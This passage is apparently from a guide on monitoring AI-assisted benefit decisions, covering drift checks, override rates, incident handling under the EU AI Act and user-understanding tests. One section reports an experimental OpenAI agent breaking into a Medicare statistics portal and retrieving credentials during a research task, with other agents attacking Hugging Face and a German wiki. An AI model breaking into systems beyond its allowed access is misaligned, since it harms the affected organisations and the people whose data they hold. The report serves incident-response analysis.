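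*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes how an owner has to balance the number of false alarms, the delay before detection, the number of cases people can check and the level of detail about subgroups. At the benefits office, the 200 random re-checks each day include only about ten claims from self-employed people, so it takes 15 days to check 149 such claims. The office could check a larger share of these claims, as long as it corrects for this when it calculates the overall error rate.

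For some groups, such as ethnic minorities or people with a particular illness, the office may not hold the data it needs for a comparison. The Omnibus added a provision that lets owners use such sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* allows this only where it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The office must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias has been corrected. The provision does not require the office to look for bias.

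The main obstacle to all this is the time re-checking takes. At ten minutes for a full assessment, 200 re-checks would take more than 33 hours, nearly as much as the five caseworkers' combined working day. Comparing only the income on the pay slip with the figure the software extracted, at 90 seconds per claim, would take five hours but would miss any other kind of error, such as a wrongly applied rule.

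A small office could start with the claims that its caseworkers assess unaided to maintain their skills. It would need to pick these claims at random, not for their difficulty. If five people each assess two a day, the office would reach 149 in three weeks. But at this pace the 1,000 re-checks in the weekly rule would take 20 weeks, so a doubling of the error rate could go undetected for months.

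A second AI model could read every pay slip again and pass disagreements to a person. This would be cheap and would find many misreadings that a small sample misses. It would not find mistakes that both models make, so the office would still need people to check some pay slips at random.

### Drift in the data

Because correct answers are expensive and often late, many monitoring tools look for changes in the data instead. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of these methods, distinguishes methods that track errors from those that compare data distributions. Tracking errors directly shows when performance drops, but requires the correct answers. Comparing distributions works without them, but can raise an alarm about a shift that doesn't affect performance.

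One of the statistics in the review is the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far one set of numbers would have to move to match another. To compare the incomes that the software extracted from equal numbers of claims in two months, the office sorts each list from lowest to highest and pairs them off, lowest with lowest. The distance is the average gap:

W = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the incomes in position i on the two sorted lists, and n is the number of claims on each.

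A harmless change can produce a larger distance than a software error. If wages rise and every claimant earns €50 more, the distance is €50, although the software reads every pay slip correctly. If a large employer changes the layout of its pay slips and the software wrongly adds €1,000 to the income of the 2% of claimants who work there, the distance is 0.02 × €1,000 = €20.

The distance can also be zero when the software is badly wrong. If parliament raises the income limit for the benefit and nobody updates the software, claimants' incomes stay the same, but the software refuses people who are now entitled to help. Specialists call this *concept drift*, a change in the relationship between the data and the right answer. Comparing incomes will not detect it, but the office would find it through re-checks or appeals, or by having someone compare the software's rules with each new law.

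The statistic is still useful for deciding where to look. If the office calculated it separately for each large employer, the changed pay slips would stand out, because the distance for that employer would be €1,000. Ordinary months will also differ a little, and December may differ more because people take seasonal jobs. The office can learn what is normal by comparing past months with one another. When the figure is unusual, the office can then re-check a sample of the affected claims, since the statistic can't show whether the recommendations are wrong.

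The software may also change while the data stays the same. The office can detect this by running the same few hundred old claims through the software after every update and checking whether the recommendations change. If the software uses generative AI, it may give different answers to the same claim even without an update, so the office has to run each claim several times to learn how much variation is normal.

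### What an override rate can tell

Caseworkers change too, as they get used to the software or tired of it. The most convenient measure of their work is the override rate, the share of all outputs they reject or change. The software can calculate it without anyone re-checking a claim, but it is weak evidence of whether oversight works.

Take a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects only 0.5% of correct recommendations, a tenth of the false alarm rate assumed for the caseworkers earlier. Out of 1,000 recommendations, or five days' work for one person, she rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones and about 5 of the 980 correct ones, an override rate of about 1.7%. Another reviewer rejects 1.7% of recommendations at random:

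| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 12 of 20 | 0.3 of 20 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 5 of 980 | 17 of 980 |
| Override rate | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 13 | 36 |

The random reviewer catches one error about every three weeks, and the review leaves decisions worse than if the office had followed the software. Hardly anyone overrides at random, but a manager could encourage something close to it by setting a target for overrides. Participants in the NIST workshops raised this kind of problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people are under pressure to meet it.

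Changes in the override rate are just as ambiguous to a manager who sees no other data. If the rate falls from 1.7% to 1.1%, the software may have improved so that only 1% of its recommendations are wrong. But the rate would fall by the same amount if the software stayed the same and the reviewer started catching only 30% of its errors instead of 60%.

To find out which it is, the office has to re-check both overrides and acceptances. In a month of 20 working days, the careful reviewer sees 4,000 recommendations and overrides about 68. Re-checking all 68 would show that about 48 were right. The errors she missed are among the recommendations she accepted, fewer than 1 in 100 of which are wrong. Re-checking 100 accepted recommendations a day, about half of them, would find about 16 missed errors in the month. That suggests she missed about 32 in total and caught 48 of 80 errors, or 60%. Her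 false alarm rate is the number of wrong overrides divided by the number of correct recommendations.

The logs can help explain a low catch rate. The office could look at how often caseworkers open the documents before they accept a recommendation, how long they take, and whether these figures change towards the end of a shift. It could also compare decisions caseworkers make unaided with those they make after seeing a recommendation, as suggested earlier for the Spanish police. Planted errors, which a later section covers, make the catch rate easier to measure because the office knows in advance which outputs are wrong.

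### Who reads the alerts

All these measures can generate alerts, and somebody has to act on them. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". At the benefits office, the best person to receive alerts is probably a senior caseworker who isn't reviewing recommendations that week. She knows what a wrong refusal looks like, and she is far enough removed from the reviews to suspect her colleagues are missing something. She also needs a deputy, access to someone who understands the statistics, and the authority to restrict or stop the software.

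Too many alerts would put her in the same position as the caseworkers. Suppose the office tracks 40 figures, such as the error rate and the override rate for each of 20 types of claim, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day. If they vary independently, at least one alert will go off on a third of days even when nothing is wrong, and she will get about eight false alarms a month. If a real problem occurs only once or twice a year, she will soon learn to assume that an alert is false.

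Ranking alerts by how much harm a delay could do would be better than raising every threshold, which would delay the detection of real problems. A jump in refusals could interrupt her immediately, while a moderate shift in incomes could wait for a weekly list. For less urgent alerts, the office could first draw a fresh sample of claims and involve her only if the sample confirms the problem. The office should also review its alerts every few months and drop or change any that have never led to action.

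### The privacy of the people who review

When owners monitor how staff oversee a system, they also monitor the staff. A log that shows whether a caseworker opened the pay slip also shows when she started work, how fast she reads and how long she was away from her desk. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, but only if the workers will be "subject to" it. The benefits software makes recommendations about claimants, so it is debatable whether this requirement covers the caseworkers who use it. General data protection and employment law applies to the logs in any case.

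In a team of five, removing names would do little to protect caseworkers, because anyone with the shift rota could match the times to a person. Rao and colleagues cite a similar concern that a third party might identify the users of AI agents from the times and details of the agents' actions. They also describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. The more finely an owner breaks down its figures, the more it learns about both the system and individual people.

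Individual figures are also less informative than they look. A caseworker sees about 80 wrong recommendations in a month. Even if the office knew all of them, chance alone could move her measured catch rate by about 11 percentage points either way, so disciplining someone for scoring 52% while a colleague scored 60% would be unfair. For most purposes the office can use figures for the whole team, which are more reliable and reveal less about each person.

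People also behave differently when they think a log could count against them. A caseworker who knows that her manager checks how long she spends on each claim can leave the pay slip open while she does something else, and the log will look like she reviewed it carefully. The office should therefore agree with staff who may see individual records and why, and keep those records out of performance reviews. It should do this before the software goes live, because it may have to keep automatic logs for at least six months.

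## Handling incidents

When an alert, a complaint or a caseworker's suspicion turns out to be right, the benefits office has a fault that may already have harmed people. IT departments have long had procedures for handling faults, but AI systems complicate them. One fault can affect thousands of decisions before anyone notices. Staff may be unable to reproduce it, and its cause often lies with the provider, whose model the office can't inspect.

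### What counts as an incident

The OECD, which advises governments on economic and social policy, defines an *AI incident* broadly as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, for example to people's health, rights or property. It is an incident if the benefits software misreads a pay slip and recommends refusing the claim, the caseworker accepts the refusal, and the claimant has to pay an overdraft fee as a result. If the caseworker spots the wrong figure before the refusal letter goes out, it is a near miss.

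The EU AI Act's term *serious incident* is narrower. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* includes the start of the definition, which covers incidents and malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An overdraft fee would almost certainly not qualify. But if the software led the office to refuse people because of their ethnic origin, that would probably be a serious incident even if it harmed nobody's health.

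*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for being vague about which incidents are serious enough to report. For instance, harm to property must be serious to count, but the category for fundamental rights has no such condition, so a single discriminatory refusal might count. The word "indirectly" in the definition also suggests that an event can qualify even if a caseworker made the final decision.

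The Act doesn't require anyone to report a near miss as a serious incident, but the office should record it. At the catch rate assumed earlier, caseworkers miss 8 errors for every 12 they catch, so three near misses of the same kind suggest about two wrong decisions that nobody has noticed.

### From the first report to the restart

The office should decide in advance who does what:

| Step | Who acts | What commonly goes wrong |
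|---|---|---|
| Report the problem | The caseworker who notices it | She corrects the claim and tells nobody, because a report takes time or could get her blamed |
| Assign a severity | The senior caseworker who receives the alerts | She rates the one claim she has seen, not all the claims the fault could affect |
| Limit or suspend the system | The team leader with authority to stop it | The team leader waits for proof of the cause while wrong refusals go out |
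| Keep the evidence | The office's IT staff and the provider | An update replaces the faulty version, or the logs expire |
| Tell affected people | The office's management | The letter comes after the deadline for an appeal, or doesn't mention the software |
| Re-examine past decisions | Caseworkers, using a list from the IT staff | They check only the claims of people who complained |
| Find the cause | The provider, using the office's evidence | The investigation stops at "human error", or each side blames the other |
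| Decide whether to restart | A senior manager, advised by someone who has tested the repair | The backlog determines the date |

The office can't wait for the provider to find the cause before it limits the software or warns claimants. It should also base the first severity rating on what might have happened. The mistake behind a single misread pay slip could affect 20 claims a day if a large employer has changed the layout of its pay slips.

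People naturally want to repair a fault right away, which can destroy evidence. Before anyone changes anything, the IT staff should save the documents the software received, its output, the model version and settings, and a record of what the caseworker saw and did. If the software runs on the provider's servers, the office should immediately ask the provider to keep the faulty version.

Even with all this, the fault may not reappear. If generative software misreads a particular pay slip only 5% of the time, a single repeat will give the correct result 19 times out of 20. The office would need 59 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake again. One correct result therefore doesn't show that the caseworker imagined the problem.

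Finding the cause usually requires information from both the provider and the office. The provider can inspect the model but may not know that the employer changed its pay slips unless the office tells it. The office can't tell whether last month's update affected how the software reads them. The contract should therefore oblige the provider to investigate, share its findings and say whether other customers have the same problem.

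Before restarting, the office should run the repaired software on the claims that went wrong and on the old claims it uses to check every update. If nobody can find the cause, the office may still reasonably restart with a safeguard that doesn't depend on knowing the cause, such as comparing every extracted income with the tax records and sending mismatches to a caseworker.

### When the law requires a suspension or a report

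Article 26 of the AI Act, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), gives owners two duties, one of which applies even if the software has not yet harmed anyone. Under this duty, an owner with reason to believe that using the software as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use. The owner must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, without undue delay.

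The office's other duty is to immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority, once it has identified a serious incident. If it can't reach the provider, the reporting rules in Article 73 apply to the office instead.

The Act takes its concept of risk from EU product law, where risk means potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for a product's intended purpose. The software's normal error rate of 2% would probably not require a suspension, but an increase to 12% among self-employed people might. The office should set the threshold for suspension before a backlog can influence the decision.

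Switching off only the recommendations to refuse claims, as suggested earlier, may not satisfy the law, because Article 26 requires owners to suspend "the use of that system". An office that prefers a partial stop should ask the authority whether this would comply.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they occurred, as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents* gives the general limit as 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which harms people in several EU countries.

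The period can also start when the owner becomes aware. If the benefits office discovers a serious incident and takes ten days to tell the provider, the provider may have only five days left. The provider can submit an incomplete report and complete it later, so neither side has a good reason to wait until it fully understands the incident. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

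According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*, the authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. Under the AI Act, providers of Annex III systems need to report only infringements of fundamental rights if they already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

artificialintelligenceact.eu still lists 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, but as with Article 72, authorities probably can't enforce it for the benefits software before December 2027.

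Article 73 of the AI Act required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not release a draft and a reporting template for consultation until 26 September 2025. *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (European Commission, 2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns, and as a way to hold providers and, to some extent, users accountable. An office should check for a final version before it builds a procedure around the template.

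Neither Article 26(5) nor Article 73 requires anyone to tell the claimant about an incident. Data protection law may require it, but only for a personal data breach likely to put her at high risk. An office could therefore report a fault to the provider and the regulator on time while the people it wrongly refused still believe the refusal was correct.

The Australian government's AI technical standard focuses on responding to incidents rather than reporting them. Agencies must define how they will handle incidents, correct them and prevent repeats. This applies to a misread pay slip as well as a catastrophe. The European rules are stricter about who must be told about the most serious incidents and how soon, but largely leave the handling of smaller ones to the system owner. A benefits office needs both approaches, since most of its incidents will fall below the EU threshold.

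### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent was an experimental internal model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Its task was to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records.

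Emails and text messages released by the government show how long it took for people to learn of the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to the early morning of 19 June. OpenAI's security team found it while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, and had documented it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI had started looking for other affected organisations only after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

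Another 29 days passed before OpenAI contacted Services Australia. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42am on 10 September, to an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The agency's security team found the message almost 36 hours later, in its daily check of the inbox. After a weekend, the team began testing whether the weakness was real, and confirmed it on 15 September. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator nine days after the email.

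In total, news of the breach took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Services Australia had no warning from OpenAI for 83 of those days. Checking the inbox sooner would have saved about a day, while better detection at OpenAI could have saved almost eight weeks.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Article 73 would not have covered an internal research model, but if a 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did. Such limits start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they would not have shortened the 54 days before that. They could also discourage a company from searching its old records, unless the law requires it to search them.

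The first notice was also partly wrong. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords or access keys, but its later statement, which Gibson quotes, lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. Early reports often contain mistakes. This is a reason for the sender to correct them quickly rather than send them late, and for the recipient to change any credentials that might be affected without waiting for confirmation.

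OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026) and acknowledged that it should have responded better. It has since added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring. OpenAI was late to disclose both the breach and another incident. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it.

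The government's own review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also found that the government's procedures worked for deliberate attacks but weren't designed for an AI system that broke in while doing research. Because officials weren't sure whether this was a new kind of incident, they did not consider its wider implications early on. Having an incident response plan was evidently not enough, since 82% of the government bodies covered by figures in an earlier report from the national audit office, ANAO, said they had one.

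The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines, including for AI systems that behave in ways their developers did not intend. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The Prime Minister called the direct effects of the breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The legislation is due in 2027, so most of the changes in Australia are still only promised.

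The benefits office could be in Services Australia's position if an outside agent entered its database, or if its provider discovered an old fault. It should give the provider a named contact and a telephone number that someone answers at weekends. Whoever takes the call should pass on anything that could affect claimants without waiting for the technical checks to finish.

### Looking back over 30,000 recommendations

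Suppose an update leads the benefits software to add €1,000 to the income of everyone who works for a particular large employer, and the office finds out after 30 working days. By then the software has made 30,000 recommendations. Reassessing them all at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or 143 working days for all five caseworkers. The office needs to find the affected claims without doing that:

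| Claims that remain | Number | Time for full reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations since the update | 30,000 | 5,000 hours |
| Recommendations to refuse, because an inflated income can't cause a wrong approval | 6,000 | 1,000 hours |
| Those with a pay slip from the employer | 400 | 67 hours |
| Those that a caseworker accepted | 180 | 30 hours |

The last group would take the team less than a day, but this depends on the office's records. If the logs don't include the employer, someone has to open all 6,000 pay slips, which takes 150 hours at 90 seconds each. If the logs don't include the software version, the office may not know what day the fault began.

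The selection also depends on the office's theory about the cause. The fault might affect every employer that uses the same payroll program, and the search would then miss most of the victims. To test this, the office could randomly choose 300 of the other 5,600 claims recommended for refusal and compare the income on each pay slip with the extracted figure. This takes seven and a half hours. If none of the 300 shows the fault, it probably affects fewer than 56 of the 5,600 claims (1%). If even one does, the office has to widen the search.

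Running the repaired software on all 30,000 claims is another useful check. Any recommendation that changes is worth reviewing, including approvals, because the fault may also have lowered some incomes. This check can't find mistakes that the old and new versions share, and generative software will also change a few recommendations by chance.

Of the 180 claims, the office should start with those from people who lost a benefit they were already receiving, since their rent may be due. It could resume their payments provisionally while it reassesses their claims. It should correct wrong refusals without waiting for people to appeal or apply again, because many will have accepted the refusal and some will have given up on the office.

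## Testing whether users understand what they are doing

Some claimants receive wrong refusals because a caseworker misunderstood what she was accepting. The benefits office can look for such misunderstandings before the software goes live. Langer and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on compliance testing, contrast checklists, which an auditor uses to confirm that something exists or has happened, with empirical tests, which are used to find out what overseers know or do.

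Their sample checklist items closely follow Article 14 of the AI Act: the overseer has received adequate training, she has been made aware that she may trust the system too much, and there is a stop button. These items are quick to tick, but a tick for training may show only that the caseworker attended a course, and a tick for the button shows only that it exists.

Other checklists have the same weakness. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a question on whether overseers are adequately trained to recognise risks, which an employer could answer from attendance records. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a check on whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. Documents cannot establish this, so someone has to watch the operators.

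Langer and colleagues also argue that a checklist can never be complete, because an auditor could always add another item, such as a skill the overseer needs or a maximum length for her shift. Without testable standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and an organisation could later defend whatever it did as the best possible option.

Empirical tests show effects, but they take time and expertise, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues therefore suggest combining them with checklists, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. If all five caseworkers have attended the course, the answer to the training question is clearly yes, and the office would never test them. It would do better to use checklists for facts that it can confirm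 from a document or at a glance, and to test knowledge directly wherever a misunderstanding could harm a claimant.

### What a caseworker needs to understand

The office can turn each thing she needs to know into a question with an answer it has agreed in advance:

| What she must understand | Test item | A good answer | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software can and can't do | "Here are five new claims. What will the software recommend, and where might it go wrong?" | She expects trouble with the claimant who has two employers | "It's 98% accurate, so it will get these right" |
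| What an output means | "The software recommends refusal with 80% confidence. Out of 50 recommendations like this, how many are wrong?" | About 10 | "None, because 80% is high" |
| What follows from her decision, and for whom | "It's three o'clock and the software recommends ending this benefit. What happens if you accept, and if you reject?" | If she accepts, the letter leaves at six and the claimant's payments stop in two weeks; if she rejects, a senior colleague rechecks the claim | "If I accept, my team leader checks it first" |
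| Whether she can undo it | "You notice the mistake ten days later. Can you still put it right?" | Yes, but only just, because the payment system needs three days | "Yes, I can change the file whenever I like" |
| When and how to escalate | "This is the third misread pay slip from the same employer today. What do you do?" | She corrects the claim and reports the pattern to the senior caseworker who handles alerts | "I correct it and carry on" |

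The office may learn as much from agreeing on the answers as from the test itself. The answer "about 10" is right only if the score is calibrated. If neither the provider nor the office has checked the calibration, the caseworker has no correct answer to learn, and the score should come off the screen until someone has checked. Training the caseworkers also won't help if the team leader and the IT staff disagree about what happens after "accept".

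### Four ways to test understanding

With *scenario questions*, the tester describes a concrete situation, asks the caseworker what would happen or what she would do, and compares her reply with the agreed answer. "What would you do?" is a better question than "Should you report this?", which hints that she should.

The test should include some questions that users can't answer from the screen, where the right response is to say so. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) examines how people read unstated details into explanations, even when the model is simple enough to be transparent. The tester could show a caseworker a refusal with the reason "income too high" and ask who has checked the income, when the screen doesn't show whether anyone has.

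*Teach-back* comes from healthcare, where a patient restates instructions in her own words so that the doctor can find out what she has misunderstood. In the benefits office, the tester asks the caseworker to explain the software as she would to a new colleague, without prompting her. He checks her explanation against a list of points, for instance that the score describes the recommendation and not the claimant's honesty. Then he corrects any mistakes and asks her to explain those parts again. Someone with a good memory can recite the manual without understanding it, so the tester should also ask the caseworker for an example of her own.

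In a *prediction task*, the caseworker sees closed claims without the software's output and predicts what the software recommended. According to *Explanation Navigator* (2026), researchers often test whether people understand a model by checking whether they can simulate its behaviour. Testers need to choose the claims carefully because the software is right 98% of the time, so a caseworker who knows benefit law could predict nearly every recommendation by working out the correct decision, even if she knew nothing about the software.

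The tester could instead use ten ordinary claims and ten that the software got wrong in a typical way, such as misreading the pay slips of people with two employers. Someone who knows only the law would get 10 of the 20 right, which is also the average score from guessing. A guesser would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so 15 is a reasonable pass mark.

A harder version is to ask users what would change the output, for example how much lower the income would have to be for the software to recommend approval. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment in which such a task revealed differences that did not appear when people only made predictions.

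The last method is *observed use*. The caseworker handles realistic claims in a copy of the system, with her usual two minutes per claim and the usual interruptions. During the session she has to accept a refusal, reverse one and report a fault. An observer notes her mistakes, hesitation and repeated attempts without helping, then interviews her. This tests whether she knows what each action does. The next section covers the separate question of whether she catches the software's errors.

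The four methods don't need a control group, so they take much less work than the experiments Langer and colleagues have in mind. If together they take two hours per person, testing all five caseworkers takes ten hours of their time and ten of the tester's. Preparing the claims and answers might take several days, but the office can reuse much of that work.

### Why self-ratings are a poor substitute

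Asking caseworkers how well they understand the software would be cheaper still, but people judge their own understanding badly. Rozenblit and Keil showed in 2002 that people think they know how bicycles and zips work until they have to explain them in detail. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a similar result for AI by Chromik and colleagues, whose participants felt they understood a system after reading its explanations but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. Researchers often collect similar self-assessments with the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which asks people whether an explanation is understandable and meets their needs.

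*The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations help people notice what a system can't do. The system answered questions about images that it received either in full colour or in greyscale, which hid the colours from it. Explanations generally raised people's opinion of the system's competence, regardless of how well it performed, although the researchers had expected them to make the limitation easier to recognise. Caseworkers who see a reason beside every recommendation could also overestimate their software, and they would then report confidently in a survey that they know its limits.

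Self-ratings can also miss improvements in understanding. In one experiment cited in the survey of user studies, explanations that revealed a model's inner workings improved people's tested understanding of the model but had no significant effect on how well they felt they understood it. An office that relied on self-ratings would have dropped these explanations even though they helped.

The accuracy of a user's self-rating may depend on the question. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) suggests that people are more likely to misjudge what they comprehend than what they are able to do. "Could you reverse a refusal?" is therefore probably a better question than "Do you understand reversals?", though the tester learns more by asking the user to reverse one.

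Confidence is still worth recording with each answer, because a caseworker who is wrong but unsure will probably ask a colleague, while one who is certain will carry on and may resist correction. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes "knowledge shields", arguments that learners use to hold on to an oversimplified view. If the caseworker says "yes, I see" after a correction, the tester should give her a new case that she can solve only if she has changed her mind.

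### How medical device makers test users

Makers of medical devices have long had to show that people can use their products safely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), revised in August 2026 for the first time since 2016. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the revision mainly brings the terminology closer to international standards and leaves the core expectations unchanged. One of those standards is IEC 62366-1, which describes the usability engineering process for medical devices. The Johner Institute lists it among the standards the FDA recognises.

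Under both documents, a manufacturer first runs *formative evaluations* while it can still change the design. These are often small trials, sometimes with mock-ups, to find weaknesses and unexpected mistakes. The final design must then pass a validation test, which the FDA described in detail in the 2016 version.

The manufacturer starts by identifying *critical tasks*, those that could cause serious harm if someone performs them wrongly or not at all. It tests all of them and defines in advance what counts as success for each. This prevents anyone from justifying a poor result afterwards, a risk that worries Langer and colleagues. In the benefits office, critical tasks would include ending a benefit that someone lives on and reversing a wrong refusal. The test should also include rare tasks if mistakes could be serious, so someone should practise switching the software off.

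Participants must represent the real users, with at least 15 from each distinct group. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks or differ in ways that affect how they use the device. The manufacturer's employees can't normally take part. By the same logic, the office shouldn't test the people who chose the software, because they know too much about it.

Participants get the same training as real users, then take the test at least an hour later, and sometimes after a day or more, because people forget. A quiz in the last ten minutes of a training course doesn't measure how much caseworkers retain.

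Participants work as independently as possible during the test. The FDA rules out asking them to think aloud, since nobody does so in normal use, although it can help in early trials. The observer also records *close calls*, mistakes that could cause harm but that the participant corrects in time. The tester asks open, neutral questions when a task depends on knowledge that can't be observed, such as a warning about when not to use the device.

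Afterwards, the manufacturer looks for the cause of every error. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. Watching them doesn't show why, but in interviews they say that the options on the screen confused them. Two participants who made no error mention the same problem, and the manufacturer would have missed them if it had only counted errors. It redesigns the screen and repeats the test, and nobody makes the mistake.

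In another example, participants skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They have read the warning and know about the risk of infection, but say "that's just not how I do it". More explanation wouldn't change their behaviour. Similarly, if a caseworker knows she should open the pay slip but never does, sending her on another course wouldn't help.

In a third example, a user means to pause an alarm but switches it off permanently because he confuses the two controls. Similarly, someone who clicks "don't ask again" on an AI agent's permission prompt may believe that she is approving only one action.

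The FDA prefers to remove such errors by changing the design. It ranks training and instructions last because they depend on people's memory. A manufacturer can't respond to a failed test by promising more training unless it has data showing that the training works. Owners most need to copy this part of the precedent. If three caseworkers misread the 80% score, the office should ask the provider to replace it with "about 1 in 5 of these is wrong" before it adds material to the training course.

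Testers can see a user press the wrong button more easily than they can see one misread a recommendation, so the method needs some adjustment for AI. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices from January 2025, the FDA warns that users may be unable to verify a device's recommendations themselves, and asks manufacturers to evaluate whether users can understand important information and apply it in real clinical decisions. Emergo by UL gives the example of a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool's manufacturer should assess whether clinicians understand what triggered an alert and the confidence level the AI assigned to it.

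### What 15 participants can reveal

The formula used earlier for random re-checks also gives the chance that a test reveals a problem. For a problem that affects one user in five, 15 randomly chosen participants give

1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.96

or a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. Rarer problems are easier to miss:

| Share of users affected | 5 participants | 15 participants | 30 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
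| 1 in 5 | 67% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 41% | 79% | 96% |
| 1 in 20 | 23% | 54% | 79% |

The FDA bases its minimum on a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, in which 60 people with different levels of experience used the same software. Faulkner drew repeated samples from this group and calculated what share of the known problems each sample had found. Samples of 15 people found 97% on average and at least 90% every time. Samples of five found 86% on average, but one found only 55%.

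These figures come from one program, and the FDA cautions that the usual formulas rest on unrealistic assumptions. People differ in how likely they are to hit a problem, and one problem can make another more or less likely. A subtle misunderstanding of a confidence score may be harder to detect in a test than a badly placed button.

Fifteen people are also too few to measure how common a problem is. If 3 of the 15 misread the score, the true share of users who misread it could be from about 4% to 48%. If none of the 15 misread it, the true share could still be as high as 18%. So the FDA treats validation as a search for problems and their causes, and sets no acceptable error rate.

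The benefits office has only five caseworkers, but it can test them all. It then doesn't have to estimate how well its current staff understand what they are doing, though it can't infer much about the people it will hire next year. The provider has users in many offices, so it does need 15 or more participants. The office should ask to see the provider's results before it buys the software.

### Testing before the office accepts the software

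Organisations often have future users try out new software before formally accepting it. The Digital Transformation Agency makes this *user acceptance testing* compulsory for Australian federal agencies that use AI. The agencies must test with diverse end users, in their work settings and with real-world scenarios. The benefits office would need to include a recent recruit, someone who works part-time and anyone who uses a screen reader, as well as caseworkers who like new technology.

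The same standard requires tests of human control and of explainability, and its notes suggest checking that representative users can understand the outputs. A note on monitoring also tells agencies to ensure that operators understand when, why and how to intervene. Notes in the standard are not mandatory unless it says so, and this one doesn't describe how to check operators' understanding, but it is a good summary of what to test. A caseworker who knows how to report a fault but not when may leave it to somebody else, and one who knows when to report it but not why may not do so when there is a backlog.

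Acceptance tests can easily end up checking only that the software runs. Users click through a few cases and sign because nothing crashed. To prevent this, the office should include the questions about understanding in the test and decide beforehand what would make it withhold acceptance. For example, every caseworker might have to show that she can reverse a refusal and report a fault. If two or more caseworkers fail the same item, the office would look for a fault in the screen or the procedure before blaming them. The test is best done before the final payment, while the provider still has a strong reason to change the screen.

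AESIA likewise expects owners to use acceptance tests to make sure a system meets the legal requirements for the work it supports. It also recommends evaluating whether people have absorbed their training, which goes further than recording attendance.

### When to test again

Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat such tests, and whether an update or a change of staff should trigger one, but some cases are clear. New caseworkers should take the whole test before they handle real claims. The office should observe users again when the screen layout changes, and ask new questions about undoing a decision when the appeals procedure changes. After an incident in which someone misunderstood the software, the office should test everyone on that situation.

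Updates are harder to judge. The FDA lets makers of modified devices limit a new test to the parts of use that the change affects. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*, reports that since May 2026 manufacturers can also consider submitting a justification with objective evidence instead of a new test, if the change affects critical tasks but the existing safeguards still work.

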